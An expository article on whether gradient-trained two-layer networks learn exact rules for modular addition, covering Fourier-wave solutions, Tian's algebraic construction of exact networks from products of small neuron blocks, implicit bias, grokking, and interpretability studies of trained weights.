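# Does gradient-based training of neural networks reach exact symbolic solutions?

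## What it means for a trained network to reach a rule

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the right answers, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. A network that recognises photographs is good enough if it is nearly always right. In arithmetic, an exact rule produces every answer, so one can ask whether the trained weights carry out that rule or only reproduce the examples. Theorists study this question on tasks small enough to work through on paper, usually addition modulo d, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and d−1, dividing the sum by d, and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock add up this way, with d = 12.

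### A table with four blanks

With d = 5 the whole task is a table of 25 cells. Suppose the training data contain 21 of them:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of exercise to a Sudoku puzzle. The puzzle is hard because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 3 comes after 2.

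The network that most of the theory deals with has two layers. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, works with it, and so do Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*. Between input and output sit a number of hidden neurons. Neuron j has three lists of d weights: a_j has an entry for each possible first number, b_j for each possible second number, and c_j for each possible answer. For the inputs x and y, the neuron adds the entries a_j[x] and b_j[y], squares the sum, and multiplies the result by c_j. The score of a candidate answer n is the total over all neurons,

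$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_j c_j[n]\,\big(a_j[x] + b_j[y]\big)^2,$$

and the answer with the highest score is the network's output. The square matters because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv, and this is the only place where the two inputs interact.

A network can fit the visible cells by storing them. For example, a neuron can store 1 + 2 = 3 by having weight 1 at x = 1, at y = 2 and at the answer 3, and weight 0 everywhere else. It adds 4 to the score for the answer 3 when both numbers match, and 1 when only one does. With one such neuron for each of the 21 visible cells, the right answer to every visible sum scores 4 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.

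This network gets every blank wrong. For 2 + 4, no neuron matches both numbers, and the eight that match one of them each add 1 to the score of an answer found elsewhere in that row or column. Those answers are 0, 2, 3 and 4. The right answer, 1, scores nothing, because no answer appears twice in the same row or column of an addition table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same sum to contrast a lookup table, which has no coherent answer for 2 + 4, with a network that computes the rule, which gives 1 even though the pair was not in its training data.

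### Numbers on a circle

A network that computes the rule needs a way to represent addition with waves and products. One way is to place the numbers 0 to 4 on a circle, 72 degrees apart, so that adding a number means rotating by its angle. Rotation handles the wrap-around in modular addition automatically, because a full turn returns to the starting point. For example, 2 is at 144 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their angles sum to 432 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 72, the position of 1.

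The numbers 0 to d−1 form a finite group under this addition. A group is a set with an operation that is associative, has a neutral element (here 0) and gives every element an inverse (modulo 5, the inverse of 2 is 3). This group is also Abelian, meaning that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. It can be laid out on a circle in more than one way. For d = 5, steps of 144 degrees work as well as steps of 72. In general, each number x can be placed at k times its basic angle, where the whole number k is called the frequency. As x runs from 0 to d−1, the cosine and sine of that angle trace waves with k periods. Any list of d weights is a sum of such waves, which make up the Fourier basis. For d = 5, only frequencies 1 and 2 are needed besides a constant, because 3 and 4 are their mirror images.

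These waves contain the entire table. Write m = x + y − n for the gap between the true sum and a candidate answer n. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\big(1 + 2\cos(72^\circ m) + 2\cos(144^\circ m)\big)$$

equals 1 when n is right and 0 when it is wrong. With m = 1, for instance, the bracket is 1 + 0.618 − 1.618. The rules for the cosine of a sum turn each term into products of a wave in x, a wave in y and a wave in n, and products are what squaring neurons can provide. Tian builds exact solutions on this principle with 3(d−1) neurons when d is odd, against d² for storing every pair. At d = 5 that is 12 against 25, and at d = 97 it is 288 against 9,409.

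Zhao gives the general form of this identity and warns that the existence of a compact solution does not prove that gradient descent finds it.

### What training does, and what zero loss leaves open

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For the two-layer network it is the squared difference between the scores and their targets (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), summed over the training pairs, after subtracting whatever constant all the scores share. Gradient descent computes how the loss L responds to each weight w and takes a small step downhill:

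$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The experimenter chooses the step size η. As η shrinks towards zero, the jumps merge into a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dw/dt = −∂L/∂w. This limit is called gradient flow, and theorists like it because they can use the tools for differential equations. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that most work on the question takes this limit, and that considerably less deals with the finite steps of real training. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and so penalizes large weights throughout training.

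None of this singles out the rule. The table above has 5⁴ = 625 possible completions, only one of which is addition, and a wide enough network can produce any of them with zero loss on the visible cells. Large networks can even fit random labels. Once the loss is zero, its gradient is zero too, so without weight decay the weights stop changing, at a point that depends on the path they took during training.

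Zhao works through an example with two weights, u and v, and a single condition from the data, u + 2v = 1. Every point on that line has zero loss. Gradient flow from u = v = 0 can move only in the direction (1, 2), so it meets the line at (1/5, 2/5), the point closest to the origin. If instead u = p² and v = q², and training adjusts p and q, the line of solutions and the loss at each value of u and v stay the same. But u and v now each move at a speed proportional to their own size, and v grows faster than u because the error acts on it twice as strongly. Starting from u = v = 0.0001, training ends near (0.007, 0.496), and as the starting values shrink further, the endpoint approaches (0, 1/2). Training therefore favors the shortest solution in the first case and a sparse one in the second, although the loss includes neither preference, and this effect is called implicit bias.

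Theorists can often say exactly what the implicit bias of gradient descent is for linear models, but they know much less about networks with nonlinear neurons. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) derives a complete expression for the bias in networks of one or two neurons, on high-dimensional data. The smallest exact solution that Tian constructs for modular addition is larger than that, with 2d neurons, or ten even when d = 5.

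Experiments show that training can reach the rule, sometimes very late. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half almost perfectly in under a thousand steps, but it had very little success on the other half until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly all of it right. They named this delayed success grokking. The delay depends on how much of the table is withheld from training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 97, because with larger shares the networks succeed on unseen pairs without the delay.

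The role of weight decay is easy to overstate. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) cites Power and colleagues for the claim that a network without weight decay keeps memorising indefinitely, but their million-step run used no weight decay. On a different table, they found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most other interventions.

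### Three uses of the word "symbolic"

Researchers often call the rule-like outcome "symbolic", a word that covers at least three properties that do not always occur together.

In the plainest sense, a network reaches a rule when it is right on every input. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses the older term exact learning for this and contrasts it with statistical learning, which requires only good results on average. A network with one wrong cell in the 97 by 97 table has an error rate of about 0.01 per cent, but it fails the exact standard, which depends on the worst input. For addition modulo d, an exact solution is a set of weights that gives the right output on all d² pairs and zero loss over the full table. Requiring zero loss is a little stricter than requiring correct answers. For example, a network for addition modulo 5 that computes its scores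 from the frequency-1 wave alone gives the right answer a score of 1 and its nearest rivals 0.31, so it never makes a mistake, yet its loss is above zero.

Other authors call a solution symbolic when parts inside the network match the structure of the task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's internal vectors break down into elements paired with positions, such as "cats" paired with "subject". They replaced the vectors with ones computed from an explicit formula of that form and found that the network's behaviour changed little if at all. The match is close but approximate, so structure in this sense comes in degrees and does not guarantee a right answer every time.

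In modular addition, the parts to look for are single frequencies. Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60 per cent of the addition table modulo 113 and split its scores into waves of different frequencies. The scores were concentrated on a few frequencies, whereas a lookup table would tend to spread over many. Freeborn concludes that the network is correct "for the right kind of reason". Philosophers have debated the same distinction since the 1980s, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why thought is systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) points out that the objection was that correct behaviour explains nothing without an account of the network's internal structure, and that nobody in the debate denied that a network can behave systematically.

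The third use is the most technical, and the theorems depend on it. Tian split the weights of the two-layer network into waves and rewrote the loss in terms of their coefficients. The loss depends on the weights only through what Tian calls sum potentials. Each is a product of three coefficients from the same neuron, two from its input weights and one from its output weights, added up over all hidden neurons. Wang and Wang average over the neurons instead and call the result a monomial potential. The potentials that combine the same frequency from the first input, the second input and the output are the wanted ones, and the rest are unwanted. The loss is zero if every wanted potential equals 1 and every unwanted potential equals 0. Wang and Wang treat these conditions as a logical expression in which each potential is a yes/no variable, which brings a discrete object into a theory of smoothly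 changing weights.

Tian's constructions show that the three uses diverge. The memorising solution, with one neuron for each of the d² pairs, is exact once every cell is included. Modulo 5, the right answer always scores 4 and every wrong answer scores 2, and adding the same constant to every score makes no difference. This solution also meets every yes/no condition, yet each of its neurons stores a single pair and contains all the frequencies. Another of Tian's solutions is exact and consists almost entirely of single-frequency pieces, but it violates the yes/no conditions because some of its unwanted potentials are not zero and cancel only when the loss adds them up. The yes/no conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for an exact solution, and a proof that training satisfies them would not rule out a lookup table.

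### Does the whole trajectory arrive?

Tian showed that exact solutions exist. Tian also showed that, for a simplified loss and a very wide network with random starting weights, each potential at first changes independently of the others, but left the rest of training beyond the scope of the paper. Wang and Wang start from there. They cite two pieces of evidence in Tian's favour, that the potentials change independently at first and that the gradient contains a direction of improvement for each one. But they write that "it remains open whether the full optimization trajectory can reach the global minimum" at which every potential has its required value.

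The separation at the start does not settle this, because it relies on the weights being random, and training immediately makes them less so. Changing a weight also alters every potential in which it appears, so a step that brings one potential closer to its target can push another away. Wang and Wang prove that the separation lasts for the whole run if the updates respect a strong rotational symmetry, but they concede that networks do not have this symmetry by default.

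Their question is also narrower than the one about the table with four blanks. Their loss runs over all d² pairs, which leaves no blanks to fill, so a proof that training succeeds there would not explain how the transformer of Power and colleagues completed the missing half of its table. The answer to their question could also be "no" without mattering much, because a network that ends on the solution with cancelling potentials has missed the minimum they describe but still gets every sum right.

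## Exact solutions to modular addition, built from parts

To show how unwanted potentials can cancel, Tian writes out the full loss for the two-layer network with squared activation. This turns a search through thousands of weights into a list of equations. Tian then solves the equations by hand, a small piece at a time, by adding and multiplying whole networks. This method, called CoGS (Composing Global Solutions), involves no training. It produces exact solutions that researchers can compare with trained weights.

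### Weights as waves

A wave of frequency k has a height and a shift, and a single complex number records both: the height is its size and the shift is its angle. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their sizes and adds their angles. Conjugation, written as a bar, reverses the angle. With such numbers as coefficients, the three weight lists of neuron j become

$$a_j[x] = \sum_{k\neq 0} a_{kj}\,e^{2\pi i kx/d},\qquad b_j[y] = \sum_{k\neq 0} b_{kj}\,e^{2\pi i ky/d},\qquad c_j[n] = \sum_{k\neq 0} c_{kj}\,e^{-2\pi i kn/d}.$$

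The weights are real, so the coefficient at −k (i.e. d−k) must be the conjugate of the one at k. The constant wave, k = 0, is missing. This is a simplification for the input weights, but it doesn't matter for the output weights, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss.

Neuron j contributes c_j[n](a_j[x] + b_j[y])² to the score of the answer n. Multiplying out the square gives a cross term, 2a_j[x]b_j[y], and two terms that involve only one of the inputs. Collecting the waves and summing over the neurons leaves two families of potentials:

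$$r_{k_1k_2k} = \sum_j a_{k_1j}\,b_{k_2j}\,c_{kj},\qquad r_{a,k_1,k_2,k} = \sum_j a_{k_1j}\,a_{k_2j}\,c_{kj},$$

and the same again with b in place of a in the second formula. The potentials sound abstract, but they are just the coefficients of the waves in the network's output. Once the scores are divided by 2d, as they are in Tian's loss, the cross terms add up to

$$\frac1d\sum_{k_1,k_2,k} r_{k_1k_2k}\;e^{2\pi i(k_1x+k_2y-kn)/d}.$$

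The addition table itself, with its average removed, is

$$\frac1d\sum_{k\neq0} e^{2\pi i k(x+y-n)/d},$$

which equals 1 − 1/d for the right answer and −1/d for every wrong one. In this sum the three frequencies are always equal and every coefficient is 1. Matching the two expressions gives the targets: 1 for the potentials r_kkk and 0 for all others. With d = 5 there are 64 potentials that draw on both inputs, of which 4 are wanted and 60 unwanted. Another 80 take both input coefficients from the same number, and all of those are unwanted.

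### The loss, term by term

Waves of different frequencies do not overlap, so the squared error of the whole table is the sum of the squared errors of its waves. Averaged over all d² pairs of inputs, Tian's formula is

$$\ell = \frac{d-1}{d} + \frac1d\sum_{k\neq0}\ell_k,$$

$$\ell_k = -2r_{kkk} + \sum_{k_1,k_2}|r_{k_1k_2k}|^2 + \frac14\Big|\sum_{p}\sum_{k'} r_{p,k',-k',k}\Big|^2 + \frac14\sum_{m\neq0}\sum_{p}\Big|\sum_{k'} r_{p,k',m-k',k}\Big|^2,$$

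where p stands for a or b.

Only the term −2r_kkk can lower the loss. Adding to it |r_kkk|² from the next sum and part of the constant in front gives |r_kkk − 1|², which is smallest when the wanted potential, r_kkk, is 1.

The rest of the second term penalizes responses to the wrong combination of inputs. For instance, if r_{k,−k,k} is not zero, the scores contain a wave that depends on x − y instead of x + y.

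The third term comes from multiplying an input wave by its own mirror image, which gives a constant. It therefore adds the same pattern to the scores for every input, which biases the network toward certain answers. The fourth term collects the waves that depend on only one of the two numbers.

The yes/no conditions from the previous section minimize each of these terms. Each potential that draws on both inputs has its own squared term, so every exact solution must set it to exactly 1 or 0. In the last two terms, however, the sum is inside the bars. Different products can yield the same wave (frequencies 1 and 3 make a wave of frequency 4, and so do 2 and 2), and the loss depends only on their total. Individual potentials of this kind can therefore be far from zero in a network that makes no errors.

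### Adding and multiplying networks

Tian adds two networks by placing their hidden neurons side by side, so adding a three-neuron network to a two-neuron network gives a network with five neurons. Tian multiplies two networks by pairing every neuron of one with every neuron of the other and multiplying their coefficients, a with a, b with b and c with c, separately at each frequency. Multiplying the same two networks gives a network with six neurons.

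Any potential r then obeys two rules:

$$r(z_1+z_2)=r(z_1)+r(z_2),\qquad r(z_1*z_2)=r(z_1)\,r(z_2).$$

The first holds because a potential is a sum over neurons. The second holds because multiplying two sums means multiplying every term in one by every term in the other. If the neurons of one network contribute s₁, s₂ and s₃ to a potential, and those of the other contribute t₁ and t₂, the six paired neurons contribute the products s_i t_j, which add up to (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)(t₁ + t₂).

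Mathematicians call a set with two such operations a semi-ring, and they call a map that preserves both operations a ring homomorphism. The "semi" is there because networks have no subtraction, since adding neurons to a network never makes it empty. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, and multiplying a network by a single neuron whose coefficients all equal 1 leaves it unchanged.

Under these rules, the conditions can be handled separately. A potential that is zero in either factor is zero in the product, so multiplying a network that removes some of the unwanted potentials by one that removes the rest eliminates them all. The wanted potentials remain nonzero as long as they are nonzero in both factors, and a final rescaling sets them to 1. Addition then combines the frequencies, since a block of neurons built for frequency 1 has zeros at frequency 2 and does not affect the block built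 for frequency 2.

Tian also gives a recipe for the factors. It starts with a single neuron u whose wanted potential is 1. For each value s among u's unwanted potentials, it pairs u with a second neuron on which that potential is −s, so that the two sum to zero. Multiplying the pairs gives a polynomial in u, such as u² + u + 1, which stands for three neurons. The recipe fails if an unwanted potential is 1, because the polynomial then has the same value on that potential as on the wanted one. Most of the simple choices of u in Tian's table have this defect, so a solution needs two of them that fail on different potentials.

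### Six neurons for one frequency

Let w be the complex number of size 1 at an angle of 120 degrees. Multiplying by w rotates a number by 120 degrees, and three such rotations make a full circle, so w³ = 1. We also have 1 + w + w² = 0, and the complex conjugate of w is w².

Take an odd d and a single frequency k. Each neuron then has just three coefficients (a, b, c) at k, and their conjugates at −k. Consider the six neurons

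(1, 1, 1), (w, w, w), (w², w², w²),

(1, −1, −1), (w, −w, −w), (w², −w², −w²).

Up to conjugation, this frequency has one wanted potential, the sum of abc over the neurons, and nine unwanted ones. Their values are easy to check by hand:

| Sum of | Upper three neurons | Lower three neurons | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc (wanted) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| a²c | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| b²c | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| ābc, ab̄c, abc̄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
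| aāc, bb̄c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ā²c, b̄²c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the neuron (w, w, w), for example, ābc is w²·w·w = w⁴ = w. Over the upper row this potential sums to 1 + w + w², which is zero. The upper row cancels seven of the nine unwanted potentials in this way. The two exceptions are a²c and b²c, where the three factors of w multiply to 1, just as they do in abc. The lower row removes these two because its minus signs make a²c and b²c negative, while abc is unchanged because it contains two minus signs, which cancel. Dividing all the coefficients by the cube root of 6 divides every product of three by 6, so abc sums to 1, which completes the construction for this frequency.

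The list is the product of two smaller networks, the upper row and the pair (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1). By itself, the pair removes every potential that takes both coefficients from the same input, but leaves ābc, ab̄c and abc̄ at 2.

It helps to see what the factors do to actual weights. The neuron (1, −1, −1) has the same wave in x as (1, 1, 1), but its waves in y and n are upside down. Together the two compute

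$$c\,(a+b)^2 - c\,(a-b)^2 = 4abc,$$

so the pair turns a squaring network into a multiplying one. Each of the three lists is a cosine, and a product of three cosines contains four waves, in x + y − n, x + y + n, x − y + n and −x + y + n. Going from 1 to w to w² shifts the last three by a third of a turn each time, so they cancel. The wave in x + y − n shifts by a full turn and adds up. After division by 2d, what remains is

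$$\frac2d\cos\frac{2\pi k(x+y-n)}{d}.$$

For d = 5, one block at frequency 1 and another at frequency 2 have twelve neurons in total. For 2 + 4, one of the blanks in the previous section's table, they give the correct answer (1) a score of 0.8 and each of the other four answers a score of −0.2. In all 25 cells, the correct answer scores exactly 1 higher than each wrong answer.

For any odd d, Tian adds up one six-neuron block for each frequency from 1 to (d−1)/2, which gives the 3(d−1) neurons mentioned in the previous section. An even d has one extra wave, which alternates between +1 and −1 and is its own mirror image. This wave needs only the pair, so addition on a clock face (d = 12) takes 5 × 6 + 2 = 32 neurons.

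Each block belongs to an infinite family, because multiplying it by any single neuron with abc = 1 keeps the loss at zero. For example, the neuron can shift the wave in x and shift the wave in n to compensate.

Tian proves that a block needs at least three neurons. One neuron fails because ābc is zero only if a coefficient is zero, and then abc is zero too. With two neurons, each of ābc, ab̄c and abc̄ must sum to zero, so each takes opposite values in the two neurons. The product of these three quantities is abc times a positive number, and it changes sign when all three factors do. So abc also takes opposite values in the two neurons and sums to zero.

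Three neurons per frequency would be enough if the a²c and b²c terms did not affect the loss. When Tian deleted the fourth term of the loss and trained on d = 7, the network settled on three neurons per frequency instead of six. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, get the same effect by changing the network. In one of their models, hidden neurons multiply two matched signals rather than squaring a sum, so the single-input terms never arise. They treat the task as a three-dimensional array with a 1 wherever n is the answer for inputs x and y. The rank of the array is the smallest number of products a[x]b[y]c[n] that add up to it, and a multiplying network can represent the array exactly if it has at least that many neurons.

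This second way of counting also applies to groups in which the order of the inputs matters, and to longer expressions such as x·y·x⁻¹. Matrix-valued building blocks called representations replace the single frequencies used in modular addition. In several examples, Shutman and colleagues find ranks well below the number of pairs, so compact exact solutions also exist for operations other than addition.

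### Four neurons and a cancelled leftover

Four neurons per frequency come very close. With i for a quarter turn, so that i² = −1, they are

(1, 1, 1), (i, −i, 1), (1, −i, i), (i, −1, i),

each divided by the cube root of 4. They too are the product of two pairs, (1, 1, 1), (i, −i, 1) and (1, 1, 1), (1, −i, i). Every neuron has abc = 1 before the division, so the wanted potential is right. The first pair removes ābc, ab̄c and the four potentials of the type a²c, and the second pair removes abc̄. Neither removes aāc or bb̄c. All the coefficients have size 1 before the division, so both of these are just the sum of the four c's, 2 + 2i, which the division reduces to (1 + i)/2.

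This leftover belongs to the third term of the loss, the fixed preference for certain answers. At frequency k, it adds the same wave in n to the scores for every x and y. An output bias would cancel this wave, but the network has no biases, so other neurons have to cancel it.

Tian gives the job to a block of six at some other frequency, k₀. Each of its neurons gets an extra piece of output weight at frequency k, the same for all six. Whatever the inputs, the squared activations of the six add up to the same total, so the extra weight produces a fixed pattern and nothing else, and the right amount of it cancels the leftover. Before the block's division by the cube root of 6, that amount is −(1 + i)/2. (The proof prints −(1 + i)/3, which ignores that the two blocks have different scale factors.)

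One block of six neurons can correct all the other frequencies at once, because each needs its own wave in the output weights. The full solution therefore has six neurons at k₀ and four at each remaining frequency, or 2d in total. This is the mixed order-4/6 solution, whose unwanted potentials cancel only in the sum. At d = 97 it has 194 neurons, compared with 288 if every frequency had a block of six. An earlier construction in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) needs up to 4d neurons, or 388.

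Tian doesn't claim that 2d neurons is the minimum. Zero loss requires at least d − 1 neurons, whatever function they compute, because every output is a combination of the neurons' output lists, and the d different target rows, with their averages removed, span d − 1 dimensions. This limit doesn't apply to networks that only have to rank the right answer first. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that two hidden neurons are enough for that if they compute a sine instead of a square.

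A solution that relies on cancellation can stop being exact when multiplied by a unit, Tian's term for a network whose wanted potentials are all 1. Tian states that multiplying any exact solution by a unit gives another exact solution, but the proof relies on the yes/no conditions, which the mixed solution does not meet. For example, a one-neuron unit that doubles a and halves b at frequency k₀, and changes nothing else, leaves abc unchanged but raises |a|² + |b|² from 2 to 4.25 (again before scaling). The correcting pattern depends on that sum, so it becomes too large to cancel the leftover exactly. Tian's statement does hold for the memorising solution and for solutions built only from blocks of six.

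### Memorising as a product

The memorising solution comes out of the same algebra. Let ω be the complex number at an angle of 360/d degrees. Multiplying the coefficient at every frequency k by ω^k shifts the whole list of weights by one place. Tian starts with a neuron that has the coefficients (ω^k, 1, ω^(−k)) at each frequency k. Its powers move the first input and the answer along together, and adding up all d of them gives a network of d neurons that ties the answer to x. In this network a potential with frequencies k₁, k₂ and k equals

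$$\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\omega^{j(k_1-k)},$$

which is d if k₁ = k and 0 otherwise. The neuron (1, ω^k, ω^(−k)) yields a second network of d neurons, which does the same for y and k₂.

In the product of the two networks, a potential that depends on both inputs is nonzero only if k₁ = k₂ = k. The single-input potentials are also zero, because each network removes those made from the other network's input. The product has d² neurons, and multiplying the coefficients by d^(−2/3) sets the wanted potentials to 1. The resulting weights are the lookup table of the previous section with the averages removed.

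So the lookup table factors too, which means that factoring alone does not distinguish rules from memory. The factors of the Fourier solutions contain two or three neurons and a single frequency, whatever d is, while those of the lookup table contain d neurons and every frequency. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study the same network in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* and also point out that some weights fit every case without being concentrated on a few frequencies.

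For every neuron in the blocks of four and six, leaving aside the correction for the leftover, abc is a positive real number, which means the angles of the two input waves add up to the angle of the output wave. According to the main theorem of Morwani and colleagues, as restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), this condition and the single frequency per neuron hold in every sufficiently wide network that maximises the margin, the lead of the right answer for a given size of weights. That result concerns which exact solution is favoured. Algebraically, solutions with 2d neurons and d² neurons are equally good, but weight decay favours some exact solutions over others.

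### From lists of neurons to distributions

All of these constructions name their neurons one by one. For very wide networks, Wang and Wang replace the list with a probability distribution over coefficients, from which one can imagine drawing the neurons at random. Each potential is then an expected value:

$$\rho_r[\mu] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Big[\prod_{i} z_i\Big],$$

where μ is the distribution, z is the set of coefficients of one neuron, and the product runs over the three coefficients that belong to the potential r.

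Both operations also work on distributions of neurons. Multiplying two distributions means drawing one neuron from each independently and multiplying their coefficients. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the potentials multiply as before. For finite networks, pairing every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other has the same effect as drawing them independently.

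Adding two probability distributions gives a measure with total mass 2, which is not a probability distribution, so Wang and Wang allow measures of any finite mass. To turn the sum back into a network, one can mix the two distributions in equal parts, which halves each one's contribution to the potentials, and then multiply all coefficients by the cube root of 2 to compensate.

Wang and Wang also give a stricter version of the rule about units, which requires every potential of the second factor to be 1, including the unwanted ones. Multiplying by that factor then changes no potential, so the rule is safe even for solutions that rely on cancellation.

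An exact solution can be specified as a distribution over neurons instead of a finite list. For odd d, each neuron gets a random frequency, random angles α and β for its two input waves, and the angle −(α + β) for its output coefficient. The angles in abc then add up to zero in every neuron, so these products reinforce each other. Each of the nine unwanted products still contains a random angle, so it averages to zero. If the coefficients have size ((d−1)/2)^(1/3), the wanted potentials are exactly 1.

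A finite network drawn from this distribution is only approximate, with errors that shrink like one over the square root of its width. The six neurons of a block belong to the same random family, but their angles make the unwanted averages exactly zero. The earlier Fourier solution in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) becomes exact only as the width goes to infinity, which is why Tian presents the finite blocks as an improvement on it.

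## What trained networks have been found to compute

Tian's blocks contain only a few neurons each, so one can look for them in the weights of a trained network. Tian did this for addition modulo 23, 71 and 127, using two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons. Tian trained the networks on 90 per cent of the addition table for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using weight decay and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Each setting was run five times, starting from different random weights.

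### Matching trained weights to the algebra

The comparison treats one frequency at a time. Tian splits the trained weights into waves, discards the small coefficients (with a threshold of, for example, 0.05), and counts the neurons that remain at each frequency. Usually four or six of the 512 remain. For a block of six, a program tries all 720 orderings of the neurons and looks for the pair and triple whose product is closest to the trained block. It also tries reversing the signs of both input waves in a neuron, which changes none of the potentials. It then compares the two factors with the ones Tian built by hand, and accepts a match if they differ by less than about 10 per cent of their size.

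About 95 per cent of the blocks factor in this way, with an error of around 0.04 on weights whose overall size is about 1. Of the blocks that factor, about 98 per cent have factors of the kinds that Tian constructed. Tian attributes most of the rest to insufficient training and near misses. The shares of the different kinds, among the blocks that factor, were:

| d | Frequencies | Blocks of four | Blocks of six that can cancel leftovers | Other blocks of six |
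|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 47.1% | 11.3% | 39.8% |
| 71 | 35 | 72.6% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| 127 | 63 | 83.0% | 2.3% | 14.1% |

As d grows, the blocks of four take over, and a single block of six can cancel the leftovers of all of them. The shares in the table work out at 1.2 cancelling blocks per network for d = 23 and 1.4 for the two larger values, close to the one that the algebra requires. (Tian prints 1.26 for d = 127, but 2.25 per cent of 63 is 1.42.)

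Training doesn't reach the smallest solution of this type, though. Counting both kinds, a trained network has about six blocks of six neurons at d = 23 and about ten at d = 127, although one would be enough. At d = 127, the network has roughly 270 active neurons, compared with 254 in Tian's mixed solution.

The 95 per cent is a share of blocks, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of trained networks match a construction from end to end. A network for d = 127 has 63 blocks. Even if only 2 per cent of blocks, scattered at random, did not match, about 70 per cent of such networks would contain at least one of them.

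Because the search covers every ordering, a failure makes it fairly certain that no product of a pair and a triple comes close. A success is weaker evidence about how the block formed, because training adjusted all 512 neurons at once and never multiplied two small networks. The factors describe only the endpoint. The search also starts after the small coefficients have been removed, so a network can match a construction while its actual loss is slightly above zero. If most exact blocks of four or six neurons factor this way, the match follows from the low loss and the low neuron count, and the remaining question is why so few neurons stay active.

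Some constructions never appeared in training. For example, multiplying two triples gives a block of nine neurons that meets all the conditions, but no run produced this block. In the kinds that did appear, the free angles clustered around symmetric values, although the algebra allows any angle. Tian takes both facts as signs of a strong implicit bias and leaves the explanation to future work.

The lookup table did not appear either, but this proves little for the runs in the table, because at d = 23 a lookup table needs 529 neurons and those networks had 512. A run with 1,024 neurons is better evidence, since the lookup table would have fit and the blocks still concentrated at four and six.

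Single-frequency neurons also appear in networks without the squared activation or Tian's loss. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports them in networks with a different loss and ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

### Clocks and pizzas

Before Tian's algebra was available for comparison, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined small transformers that had learned modular addition. They found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activations. At each frequency, the network placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, and Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between the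 inputs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza. They fixed the attention so that it could only average its inputs. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them. For 2 and 4 modulo 5, at 144 and 288 degrees, that direction is 216 degrees, and doubling it gives the sum of the two angles. However, the average of two distant points lies close to the centre. Here it is 0.31 from the centre of a circle of radius 1. On a clock face with twelve hours, 3 and 9 average to the exact centre, which has no direction, so the network needs another frequency to handle them.

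The two methods produce different scores. With m = x + y − n as before, one frequency k contributes

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k m}{d},\qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{\pi k(x-y)}{d}\Big|\,\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{d}.$$

In the Pizza algorithm, the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, x − y. Zhong and colleagues tested for this by measuring what share of the variation in the right answer's score remains when x − y is held fixed. They reported 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network, and used 0.6 as the threshold between the two. They also found networks that contained both algorithms. This was a problem for the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data end up with similar internal solutions.

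McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) defend the hypothesis in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that both methods implement the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 11 is in both sets.

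A cosine can pick out a coset exactly if its frequency divides the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, for example, all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 form a coset and receive the same value. The modulus 67 is prime, so its numbers do not divide into such sets, but numbers close together on the circle for a given frequency receive similar values. McCracken and colleagues call such a cluster an approximate coset. On their account, each neuron responds when the answer is in a particular cluster, and the output layer combines clusters from several frequencies until one answer stands out.

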